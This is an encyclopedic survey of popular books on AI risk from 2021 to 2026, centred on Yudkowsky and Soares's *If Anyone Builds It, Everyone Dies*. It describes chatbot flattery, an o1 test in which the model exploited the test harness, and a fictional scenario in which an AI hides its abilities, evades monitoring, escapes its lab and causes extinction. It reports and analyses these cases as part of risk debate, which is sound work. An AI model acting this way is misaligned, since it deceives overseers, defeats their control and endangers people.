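# Popular books on AI risk in the language-model era, 2021–2026

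## Which books are these, and what should a reader know first?

Since 2021, dozens of books for general readers have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Some authors expect human extinction. Others report on the companies that build the technology, dismiss the danger as hype, or think AI will make life much better. The best-known title is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025, hereafter *If Anyone Builds It*), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's.

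This report covers trade books from 2021 to 2026 that are mainly about the danger of advanced AI, whether the author affirms the danger or denies it. A trade book is one that a publisher sells to the general public through ordinary bookshops, unlike a textbook or an academic monograph. *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, came from an academic press, so it is not in the table below, but it is discussed here because it is about the same subject. Paris Marx's *Hyperscale* (2026) falls just outside the scope because it is about data centres, and the publisher's description puts the greatest threat in the damage they already do, not in "the spectre of AI". Josh Tyrangiel's *AI for Good*, which McKinsey's *10 books, one big question* (2026) recommends, is also outside the scope because it is about people who use AI to fix practical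 problems.

### From GPT-3 to agents

In June 2020 the company OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. GPT-3 was a large language model, an AI system that predicts text, with more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as its predecessor. It could write a passable essay or a simple computer program without separate training for either. Few people outside the field used it. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher discussed it in *The Age of AI* (November 2021), a year before most of their readers could try anything similar.

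That changed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make the chatbots possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies then building the strongest models.

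The statement included no mechanism, date, probability or proposal for a particular law, which is a large part of why people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It is good evidence that people at the top of the industry shared the fear of extinction, but it gives no evidence about how extinction would happen, so the books had to explain that.

Among the first were *The Coming Wave* (September 2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and *Uncontrollable* (November 2023), by Darren McKee, a Canadian policy adviser. In 2025 companies began to sell agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *If Anyone Builds It* and James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* both came out that September. Barrat, whom Wikipedia's article on the book describes as a documentary filmmaker, had already written a warning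 about superintelligence in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT.

Robert Wright's *The God Test* and Cory Doctorow's sceptical *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* came out in June 2026 (the latter was announced in a forum post, *Cory Doctorow's new book on AI is out today!*, 2026). Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* followed in September and Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* in October. A book takes a year or more to get from manuscript to shop, and AI changes quickly, so the book's examples are often a generation of models out of date when it goes on sale.

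### How engineers make a language model, and an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random. Engineers collect text from the web, books and computer code, and split it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely.

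The software measures the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. If the text runs "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. At 0.9, it would be 0.11. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the average error falls.

Nobody writes facts or rules into a language model by hand. Researchers bet that a model would learn them by predicting text, because the next line of a chemistry textbook is hard to guess without having learned something like chemistry. Kirkus Reviews (2026), reviewing *The AGI Chronicles*, quotes Roose's account of their reasoning, which was that a model "forced to get very good at next-word prediction" would need a rich understanding of the world. The approach worked, but although engineers can read every weight in a model, in most cases they can't tell what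 the weights do together.

A model at this stage only continues text. If a user types a question, it may continue with five more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. So engineers train it further on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, called the reward. The training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In recent years companies have added a lot of training on tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests.

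This training selects for outputs that score well, but a good score is only a stand-in for what the engineers wanted. A rater may prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and a program may pass its tests without solving the problem. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Nobody in this literature denies that small misalignments happen, but the authors disagree about whether these are ordinary faults that engineers will find and fix or early cases of a problem that gets worse as the systems get stronger.

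Turning a model into an agent takes surprisingly little. A user sets a task, such as repairing a fault in a website. The model writes a command, perhaps to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats for minutes or hours until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. Companies now train models heavily on tasks of this kind, but the models still produce one token after another. A chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an agent that holds the password to a server can delete the files itself by mistake.

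### The classic case

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous predates these systems, and general readers met it mainly in two books. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a system far more intelligent than people could take control of the future and that its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare. The Center for AI Safety, in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, credits the book with having "launched modern AI safety concerns". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote one of the field's leading textbooks, according to Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the mistake is to give machines fixed objectives, and that a machine unsure of what people want would have reason to accept correction.

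The case has four steps.

1. **A system can be very capable and have almost any goal.** Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. A chess program shows the idea. One part works out where each move leads, and another part scores the positions that result. A programmer can reverse the scores, so that the program plays to lose, and leave the search as it was. The thesis establishes only that skill and bad goals *can* go together. To show that a real superintelligence would have a bad goal takes a further argument, about how hard alignment is.

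2. **Most goals give a system reasons to gain power.** The name for this is instrumental convergence. Money and computing power are useful for curing a disease and equally useful for something pointless, and a system that someone has switched off achieves neither. Hinton put it this way to Joshua Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*: one "very general subgoal" helps with almost all goals, namely to "get more control". The step applies to systems that plan over the open world. A chess program has no use for money, because nothing it can do reaches beyond the board.

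3. **Capability may rise fast.** If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. This is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. The Next Big Idea Club's summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* places the turn just after AGI, or artificial general intelligence: AI that matches people across most intellectual work. (OpenAI's own definition, which Lovely quotes in *Obsolete* (2026), speaks of a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".)

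4. **Human control may then fail.** People correct a machine by noticing that something is wrong and then switching it off or retraining it. If the second step holds, the system has a reason to prevent both. If the third holds, it may be able to do so before anyone notices. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, as expanding.mind's outline of *Human Compatible* records: whoever creates a superior intelligence loses control of their own future, much as gorillas now depend on what humans decide.

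A simple equation clarifies the dispute over the third step. Suppose capability, *C*, grows at a rate of *kCᵃ*, where *k* is a constant. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *a* is greater than 1, each gain more than makes up for the difficulty of the next, and on paper capability reaches infinity in a finite time. If *a* is less than 1, research problems get harder faster than the AI researchers improve, and percentage growth keeps slowing. Bostrom and his critics had no data for estimating *a*, because no AI system in 2014 could do AI research. According to expanding.mind's outline of *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark expects the speed of growth to affect who ends up in charge, with a fast rise favouring a single dominant power and a slow one leaving several.

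The four steps are not equally important to the argument. It can survive without the third, because even if AI's rise is slow, people might hand over control bit by bit and be unable to take it back. Without the second, it mostly becomes a worry about accidents and misuse, which are serious but familiar. The probabilities of the steps also multiply, so a reader who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives the conclusion about 40%. That is alarming for a catastrophe but well short of the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title. Their book and similar books keep this outline, except that the goal in the first step now comes from training instead of being written by a programmer.

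### The books

The table groups seventeen books by their main claim, which does not always match the author's profession. Wright and Lovely are journalists, but each wrote a book that argues a case, so the table lists both among the warnings. Katie McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and several of these books are hard to classify. Wright, for example, whom Publishers Weekly's review of *The God Test* found "intriguing but unconvincing", thinks that today's decisions could lead to catastrophe or to a much better world. Doctorow is more sceptical of the industry's promises than of the technology. Brandi Field (2026), in *Human cost of AI bubble outweighs tech's potential*, reports that Doctorow is criticising the story that AI can replace workers and keep technology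 companies growing forever, and Anita Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, finds him untroubled by AI as an existential threat.

| Book | Author | Published | Author's trade | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warnings** | | | | |
| *The Coming Wave* | Suleyman, with Michael Bhaskar | September 2023 | AI executive; writer | Keeping AI under human control is vital, though difficult |
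| *Uncontrollable* | McKee | November 2023 | Policy adviser | Superintelligence may come soon, beyond anyone's control |
| *Nexus* | Yuval Noah Harari | September 2024 | Historian | AI makes decisions itself and could undermine democracy |
| *Genesis* | Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie | November 2024 | Statesman; technology executives | AI promises discovery but could displace human judgement |
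| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Leaders of MIRI | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* | Barrat | September 2025 | Documentary filmmaker | After AGI, capability could escalate beyond human control |
| *The God Test* | Wright | June 2026 | Journalist | AI is an evolutionary threshold that demands international governance |
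| *Obsolete* | Lovely | September 2026 | Journalist | Companies aim to replace human labour; people must intervene |
| **Reporting** | | | | |
| *Supremacy* | Parmy Olson | September 2024 | Journalist | Rivalry and money bent OpenAI's and DeepMind's ideals |
| *Empire of AI* | Karen Hao | May 2025 | Journalist | OpenAI expands like an empire, at others' expense |
| *The Infinity Machine* | Sebastian Mallaby | March 2026 | Journalist | Demis Hassabis built DeepMind to reach superintelligence |
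| *The AGI Chronicles* | Roose | October 2026 | Newspaper columnist | Time to align powerful AI is running out |
| **Scepticism** | | | | |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | September 2024 | Computer scientists | Much AI, especially for predicting people, does not work |
| *The AI Con* | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | May 2025 | Linguist; sociologist | AI is marketing hype that profits large companies |
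| *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Doctorow | June 2026 | Novelist and activist | AI replacing workers is a story sold to investors |
| **Optimism** | | | | |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Ray Kurzweil | June 2024 | Inventor | People will merge with AI by 2045 |
| *Superagency* | Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato | January 2025 | Technology investor; writer | Wide access to AI gives people more power |

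All seventeen books came out after ChatGPT, the earliest nine months later, and five date from 2026. *The Economist* named one of those five, Mallaby's life of the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, one of its best books of the year (Year-End Lists, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the most eminent of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement, has written *Smarter Than Us* (2027) with Patchen Barss, but it is not yet out, and booksellers expect it on 26 January 2027. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and, according to Penguin Random House's page on him, now advises policymakers on AI safety.

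## What does "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" argue?

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It* is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They insist that they are not exaggerating. They write that the "default outcome is lethal" but that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still decide not to.

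These conditions leave room for a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible. They expect that people could learn to align a superintelligence through trial and error, as they learned to fly, if the failures didn't kill everyone. They hope that life from Earth will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They give no date for superintelligence, and they don't say whether it will come from language models or need some new method. If progress stops before anyone builds it, their prediction doesn't apply.

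*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides intelligence into two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. A driver going to the airport predicts that a light is about to turn yellow, and steers by choosing turns that lead to the airport. Most of the argument is about how an AI comes to steer at all and what outcomes it ends up steering toward.

The book is short, at about 60,000 words, and is written for a broad audience (Soares, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*). MIRI's communications staff assembled a free online supplement that contains much of the detailed defence of its argument, with a page of common questions and longer discussions for each chapter.

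### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say how a superintelligence would kill people, but they don't think this weakens their forecast of extinction. They divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a melting ice cube, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, nobody can predict all the moves that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, will make against an amateur, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date of superintelligence, the type of AI and the manner of death as hard calls, and extinction as an easy one. The extinction story in the middle of the book therefore illustrates one way it could happen.

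The comparison shows that a forecast can be sound when it predicts an outcome but not the steps leading to it. But physicists know why ice melts, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so confidence in the book's forecast has to come from its premises.

### The premises

There are six, and they roughly follow the order of the chapters.

1. Engineers grow a modern AI and do not craft it, so nobody chooses or understands most of what happens inside. This is an observation.
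2. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks produces a system that behaves as if it wants things. This is an argument, with illustrations from animals and machines.
3. What the system comes to want is not what its makers trained it for. This is mainly an analogy with evolution, which the authors support with observations of chatbots.
4. Almost none of the things it might want would go best with living people around. This is an argument.
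5. In a conflict between people and a superintelligence, people would lose. This is an argument, and partly a matter of definition.
6. The first real test comes at a point where failure kills everyone, so nobody gets a second try. This is an argument, which the authors back with cases from engineering.

The argument depends mostly on the claims that training misses its target and that there is only one try. An AI with the goals its makers intended would have no reason to fight them. If people could survive a failure, they could correct bad goals over several attempts, as they corrected flaws in aircraft. The claim that people would lose a fight with AI matters largely because losing would rule out further attempts. The claim that engineers grow AI is the least disputed of the six, and it implies no danger by itself, since farmers grow wheat without understanding every gene.

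### Grown, not crafted

The second chapter is titled "Grown, not crafted". In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares described training as a process that tunes trillions of little knobs, trillions of times. He said that people understand the tuning process, but that after a year of it the machine can hold a conversation and "nobody knows quite why". If the machine then threatens a reporter, he said, nobody can trace exactly why it did that either.

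The book contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. As MIRI's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* explains, Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained every number in the program and predicted fairly well the effect of changing it. Nobody can do this for a language model. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the problem to trying to predict a person's behavior from their DNA.

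In MIRI's most telling example, researchers succeeded in correcting a model's mistake. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had worked out which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small language model. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the strongest activity was at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those positions, and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. MIRI guesses that this kind of research has come between a five-thousandth and a fiftieth of the way it needs to.

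People who build or study the systems describe them in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg similarly notes that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works. However, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of not knowing how the systems work. According to MIRI, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue.

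### Why success looks like wanting

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 3* uses "want" to describe how an AI behaves, whether or not it has feelings. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, uses the word in the same way and gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

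MIRI's *The Road to Wanting* builds up to this gradually. A thermostat keeps a house between two temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever. Some animals are almost as inflexible. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for anything wrong. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. He reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Her behaviour was more useful in a changing world, and it also looked more like she wanted the cricket in the burrow.

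*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this to training. A driver who has memorised a list of turns and one who has learned the map will both arrive on an ordinary day, but only the second can find another way when a road closes. Similarly, the book argues, training that rewards success across many different tasks will favour whatever inside the system works like a map and a search for routes. It will also favour persistence, even if nobody asked for it, because persistence helps the system succeed.

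The book's real-world example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1, in which the model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The server was not running because of a fault in the set-up. The model found a gap in the surrounding test system, started the server itself and added a command that printed the text.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, calls this chapter's argument "subtle". The argument gives quite good support for expecting an agent to persist within a task, but it is easy to mistake for a stronger claim. An agent that gets round every obstacle to repair a website need not want anything once the website works. The book's extinction forecast also requires the system to have goals that reach beyond its current task.

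### You don't get what you train for

Natural selection rewarded human ancestors only for passing on their genes. An alien who knew this, and knew that fat, sugar and salt had kept those ancestors alive, might predict that modern people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good*, an essay whose author cooked the dish, recounts this illustration from the book. People mostly prefer ice cream. Its fat and sugar make sense, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could have predicted that people would want it cold. People have also invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy, so they can enjoy a sweet taste without the energy that made the taste useful to their ancestors.

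MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains why this happens. A squirrel that understood winter, food and mating could hoard nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter before they had one. Evolution could much more easily produce an instinct to bury nuts, and the instinct worked. Similarly, genes that linked sweetness to pleasure were simpler than genes for a concept of nutrition, and sweet food was nutritious for a very long time, until people became clever enough to make sweets.

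Timing matters to the argument because the problem can be hard to see early on. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone watching early humans would have thought things were going well, since they ate roughly what they needed. An observer would have had to know to look for signs such as people gorging on honeycomb to see that the drive to eat could diverge from its original purpose.

MIRI holds that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights, works in a similar way. It strengthens whatever improves the score soonest, which may be a shallow drive. As evidence, the supplement cites chatbots' flattery, which some have kept up even with users who were losing touch with reality. A model that was trying to help would stop praising those users. MIRI also counts hallucinations, false statements that chatbots make confidently, as a sign of misalignment as well as weakness.

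The analogy to evolution can't prove the point. Unlike natural selection, engineers choose the training data, watch the results and change the method. The fourth chapter discusses this difference, as MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4* notes. The observations of chatbots are more direct evidence, but they show small misalignments in weak systems. The book uses both to argue that strong systems would have large misalignments.

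### From flattery to a world without users

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that leaves its users better off. It can't measure that, so it trains the chatbot using a button that users press when they like an answer. In 90 out of 100 training conversations, the most helpful answer is also the one that users like. In the other 10, users press the button for praise but not for honest advice, perhaps because they have shown the chatbot a bad business plan. The figures are invented, but the problem is the one MIRI describes.

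In 100 conversations, a model that always steers toward helping would win approval 90 times, while one that always steers toward approval would win it all 100 times, so training pushes the weights toward seeking approval. If the company notices and removes the 10 misleading conversations, both models score 90 out of 90, and training no longer favors either one. Approval is also only one of many goals that fit the data. Satisfied users and messages full of thanks nearly always came together in training, so the system may have come to steer toward the thanks.

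| What the system steers toward | Approvals in 100 conversations | What would satisfy it best, given great power |
|---|---|---|
| Users are better off | 90 | People whose lives go well |
| Users press the button | 100 | People it has made easy to please, or a machine that presses the button |
| Messages full of delight and thanks | 100 | Artificial partners that write such messages without pause |

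While the system can only write replies, all three goals produce much the same visible behavior. The chatbot is polite and useful but flatters users a little too much, and the company may train some of that away. The behavior diverges when the system has more options. If it can choose its conversations, it will do better with users who are easily impressed. If it can run other programs, it can create its own conversation partners. A program doesn't get bored or sleep, and in the minute a person takes to type perhaps forty words, it can produce thousands of grateful messages, each fitting the system's goal better than anything a person would write.

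At that point no human could satisfy the preference as well as the programs do. People also use land and electricity that could run more programs. The company never asked for any of this, and the system could describe perfectly what the company wanted and still not act on it.

Shallow drives of this kind are one way for training to go wrong, but MIRI does not predict this particular outcome and expects the real one to be messier and stranger. The step from flattery to artificial users is the part nobody has observed.

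### Why almost no goal needs people

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this premise with a parable about the Correct-Nest aliens, intelligent birds who evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. To them, thirteen is correct and nine is plainly wrong. They might expect any wise being to agree, but humans understand prime numbers and still don't care how many stones are in a nest. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would likewise understand what people mean by kindness without being motivated by it.

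MIRI's *Orthogonality* supports the parable with the example of a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person can work out how to make a great many cubes, and won't stop because cubes are boring, even though the person's real goal is to feed the family. Another mind could have the same planning ability and act on it directly, without needing to feed a family. It could "ace a written exam on ethics" and still go back to making cubes.

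Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. MIRI accepts that the thesis leaves open which goals are easy to instil. The argument that an AI is likely to have pointless goals depends on a further claim, that training fails to produce the goals developers intend.

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* then argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Elon Musk has proposed an AI that seeks to understand the universe, on the theory that it would keep people because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people are not the most efficient way to produce truths, so an AI with this goal would probably use the matter in their bodies for something more efficient. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters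 5 & 6)*, Dineen's (2026) summary for a university course, they make a similar point with horses. People fed and looked after horses while they needed them, and kept far fewer once they had cars and tractors.

A natural response is that a superintelligence could spare humanity using almost none of its resources. One of the birds in the supplement makes this point about aliens, saying that if they can travel among the stars, they could surely manage a few correct nests. The other bird answers that the aliens give correct nests no priority, rather than a low one. This reply depends on the AI not caring about people at all. If training left it with even a weak concern for them, the small amount of resources needed to spare them would start to matter.

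### Why people would lose

Part of this premise is true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that surpasses all of humanity at planning, strategy and invention, so it would out-think its opponents. They also have to argue that out-thinking people is enough to defeat them physically, even for a system that starts out inside a computer.

The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the questions the chapter covers, including how a system without a body could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology. The authors expect that a superintelligence could escape onto the internet, improve itself and invent new biotechnology. They again use the chess engine Stockfish to show that a player can lose without understanding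 the winning move in advance. But chess players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. A superintelligence would start with few resources, so the authors have to argue that it could get more before people stopped it.

### One try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty of alignment. Engineers can test their ideas on an AI before the gap, while it is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try", when the AI is strong enough to succeed if it tries. Yudkowsky had made the same claim in *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons to expect disaster, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

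Yudkowsky defends this claim at length in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The claim is compatible with engineers learning from weaker systems, and it doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. He argues that the last step differs from every earlier test, because a test is safe only while the AI can't win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. An intelligent thief would return the ten dollars. The premise depends on how much engineers can learn about a dangerous system from safe tests.

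The engineering cases are about projects where mistakes are hard to reverse. In 1982 engineers on Earth sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers had planned to correct errors remotely, but the lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky expects any scheme to correct a superintelligence after launch to have the same weakness, because an error could disable the means of fixing it.

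Mars Observer failed in a different way. NASA lost the $813 million probe three days before it was to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce those eleven months on the ground.

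The example of nuclear reactors adds two difficulties, speed and a narrow margin for error. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* generations, the reaction has changed by a factor of *kⁿ*. If *k* is 0.99, a thousand generations reduce it to about one part in 23,000. If *k* is 1.01, they multiply it about 21,000 times, and a thousand generations can pass in a second or less. Reactor engineers know that the threshold is at 1, but nobody knows where the corresponding threshold is for an AI. The Soviet engineers at Chernobyl had a physical theory and written handbooks, and they still lost control of a reactor during a safety test.

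The book also compares controlling a superintelligence to computer security, where engineers face an opponent. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, an attacker looks for weak points. A program may work for millions of ordinary users and still fail on one strange input that an attacker has designed. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would attack the safeguards around it in the same way.

Each of these analogies covers only part of the problem. The authors conclude from them that skilled people with good theories still fail at such projects, and that AI companies don't have good theories. The eleventh chapter is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (MIRI, *Resources for Chapter 11*). Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's procedures to make a contagious virus that stops ageing. The engineer would refuse, because those procedures start from a design that ought to work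 for known reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence either.

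## How does If Anyone Builds It say extinction would happen, and what does it ask of governments?

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It* is fiction. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. Unlike the chatbots of 2025, Sable has a lasting memory like a person's, gets better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Yudkowsky and Soares follow it from its first big test to human extinction.

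### The story of Sable

Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips and sets it hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's monitoring no longer recognises it, and Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants without the company's limits. It solves some modest problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone, because a proof would attract attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and train the model further on the night's work, unknowingly building Sable's plans into later copies. They then sell the model to other companies.

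The copies begin to cooperate, and one gets out of Galvanic's control. It can't simply make itself smarter, because it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. Training a stronger version might give that version different goals, and Sable doesn't yet understand its own workings well enough to prevent this. So it spends months gathering money and influence and holding back rival AI projects. It still needs people to keep the machines running, so instead of killing everyone it causes a pandemic that leaves the infected with cancer, and people turn to Sable for treatments. Six months later a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers come back, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

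Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own mind. It redesigns itself repeatedly, becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs anyone. Its machines multiply until waste heat limits their growth, and it lets the Earth get hot enough to boil the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but even if it didn't, they would die from the heat, or when solar collectors covered the farmland or blocked the sun.

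### What the story is for

In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They point out that even when each choice a storyteller makes is plausible, a few of them together soon make the whole story unlikely. They forecast only that people lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the story close to the present because that was easier to write, and they sketch other ways it could begin (*Why did you pick this setup?*). Progress might stall for a decade until someone finds a better algorithm, or AI might improve gradually, with engineers patching each fault, until the systems are strong enough to push people aside. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that readers wouldn't attribute the disaster to a cynical view of AI companies (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*). They also slowed the plot down.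 In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say Galvanic could plausibly just tell Sable to improve itself, which would take the story straight from the first night to the superintelligence.

The scenario's opening relies on the most invented technology. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what a film version changed. The film-makers dropped both Sable's lasting memory and its gains from running on more machines. They thought stronger versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and didn't mean the cuts as a criticism of the book's realism. Sable's sudden change in a single night is harder to remove, because it means nobody sees a weaker system try to escape and fail. Reviewers who expect gradual progress find this sudden change the least convincing step.

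One story can't show that every path leads to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ten or a hundred stories would be more persuasive, and they base their case on the arguments in the first part of the book.

### From a magazine essay to a treaty

Yudkowsky had proposed this remedy before the book came out. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he replied in *Time* that six months was far too short. He wanted the largest computing clusters shut down and large training runs banned worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added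 that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if stopping large training runs required it.

*If Anyone Builds It* asks for the same halt and suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless inspectors can check what the chips are doing. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the price of nine such chips, Nvidia's H100s, at $270,000 or more, so the limit would affect very few private owners. They argue for a low limit, without claiming to know that nine chips are dangerous, because a limit set too high would kill everyone and one set too low would only hold up a few people's projects. People could keep today's chatbots, though they would change less often.

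Members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help, according to the supplement's introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft in response. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), called for a moratorium above a certain amount of computing power, but few concrete texts of this kind existed then.

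### What the draft treaty would do

The annotated draft has fifteen articles. The first forbids each country to build superintelligence or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. The second defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new model will have this ability, so Article IV sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

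- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers must report the training in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can monitor it and order a pause.
- **Below 10²²**, anyone can train a model without permission.

A stricter limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist. Companies have published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't recall them, but they can try to prevent large improvements.

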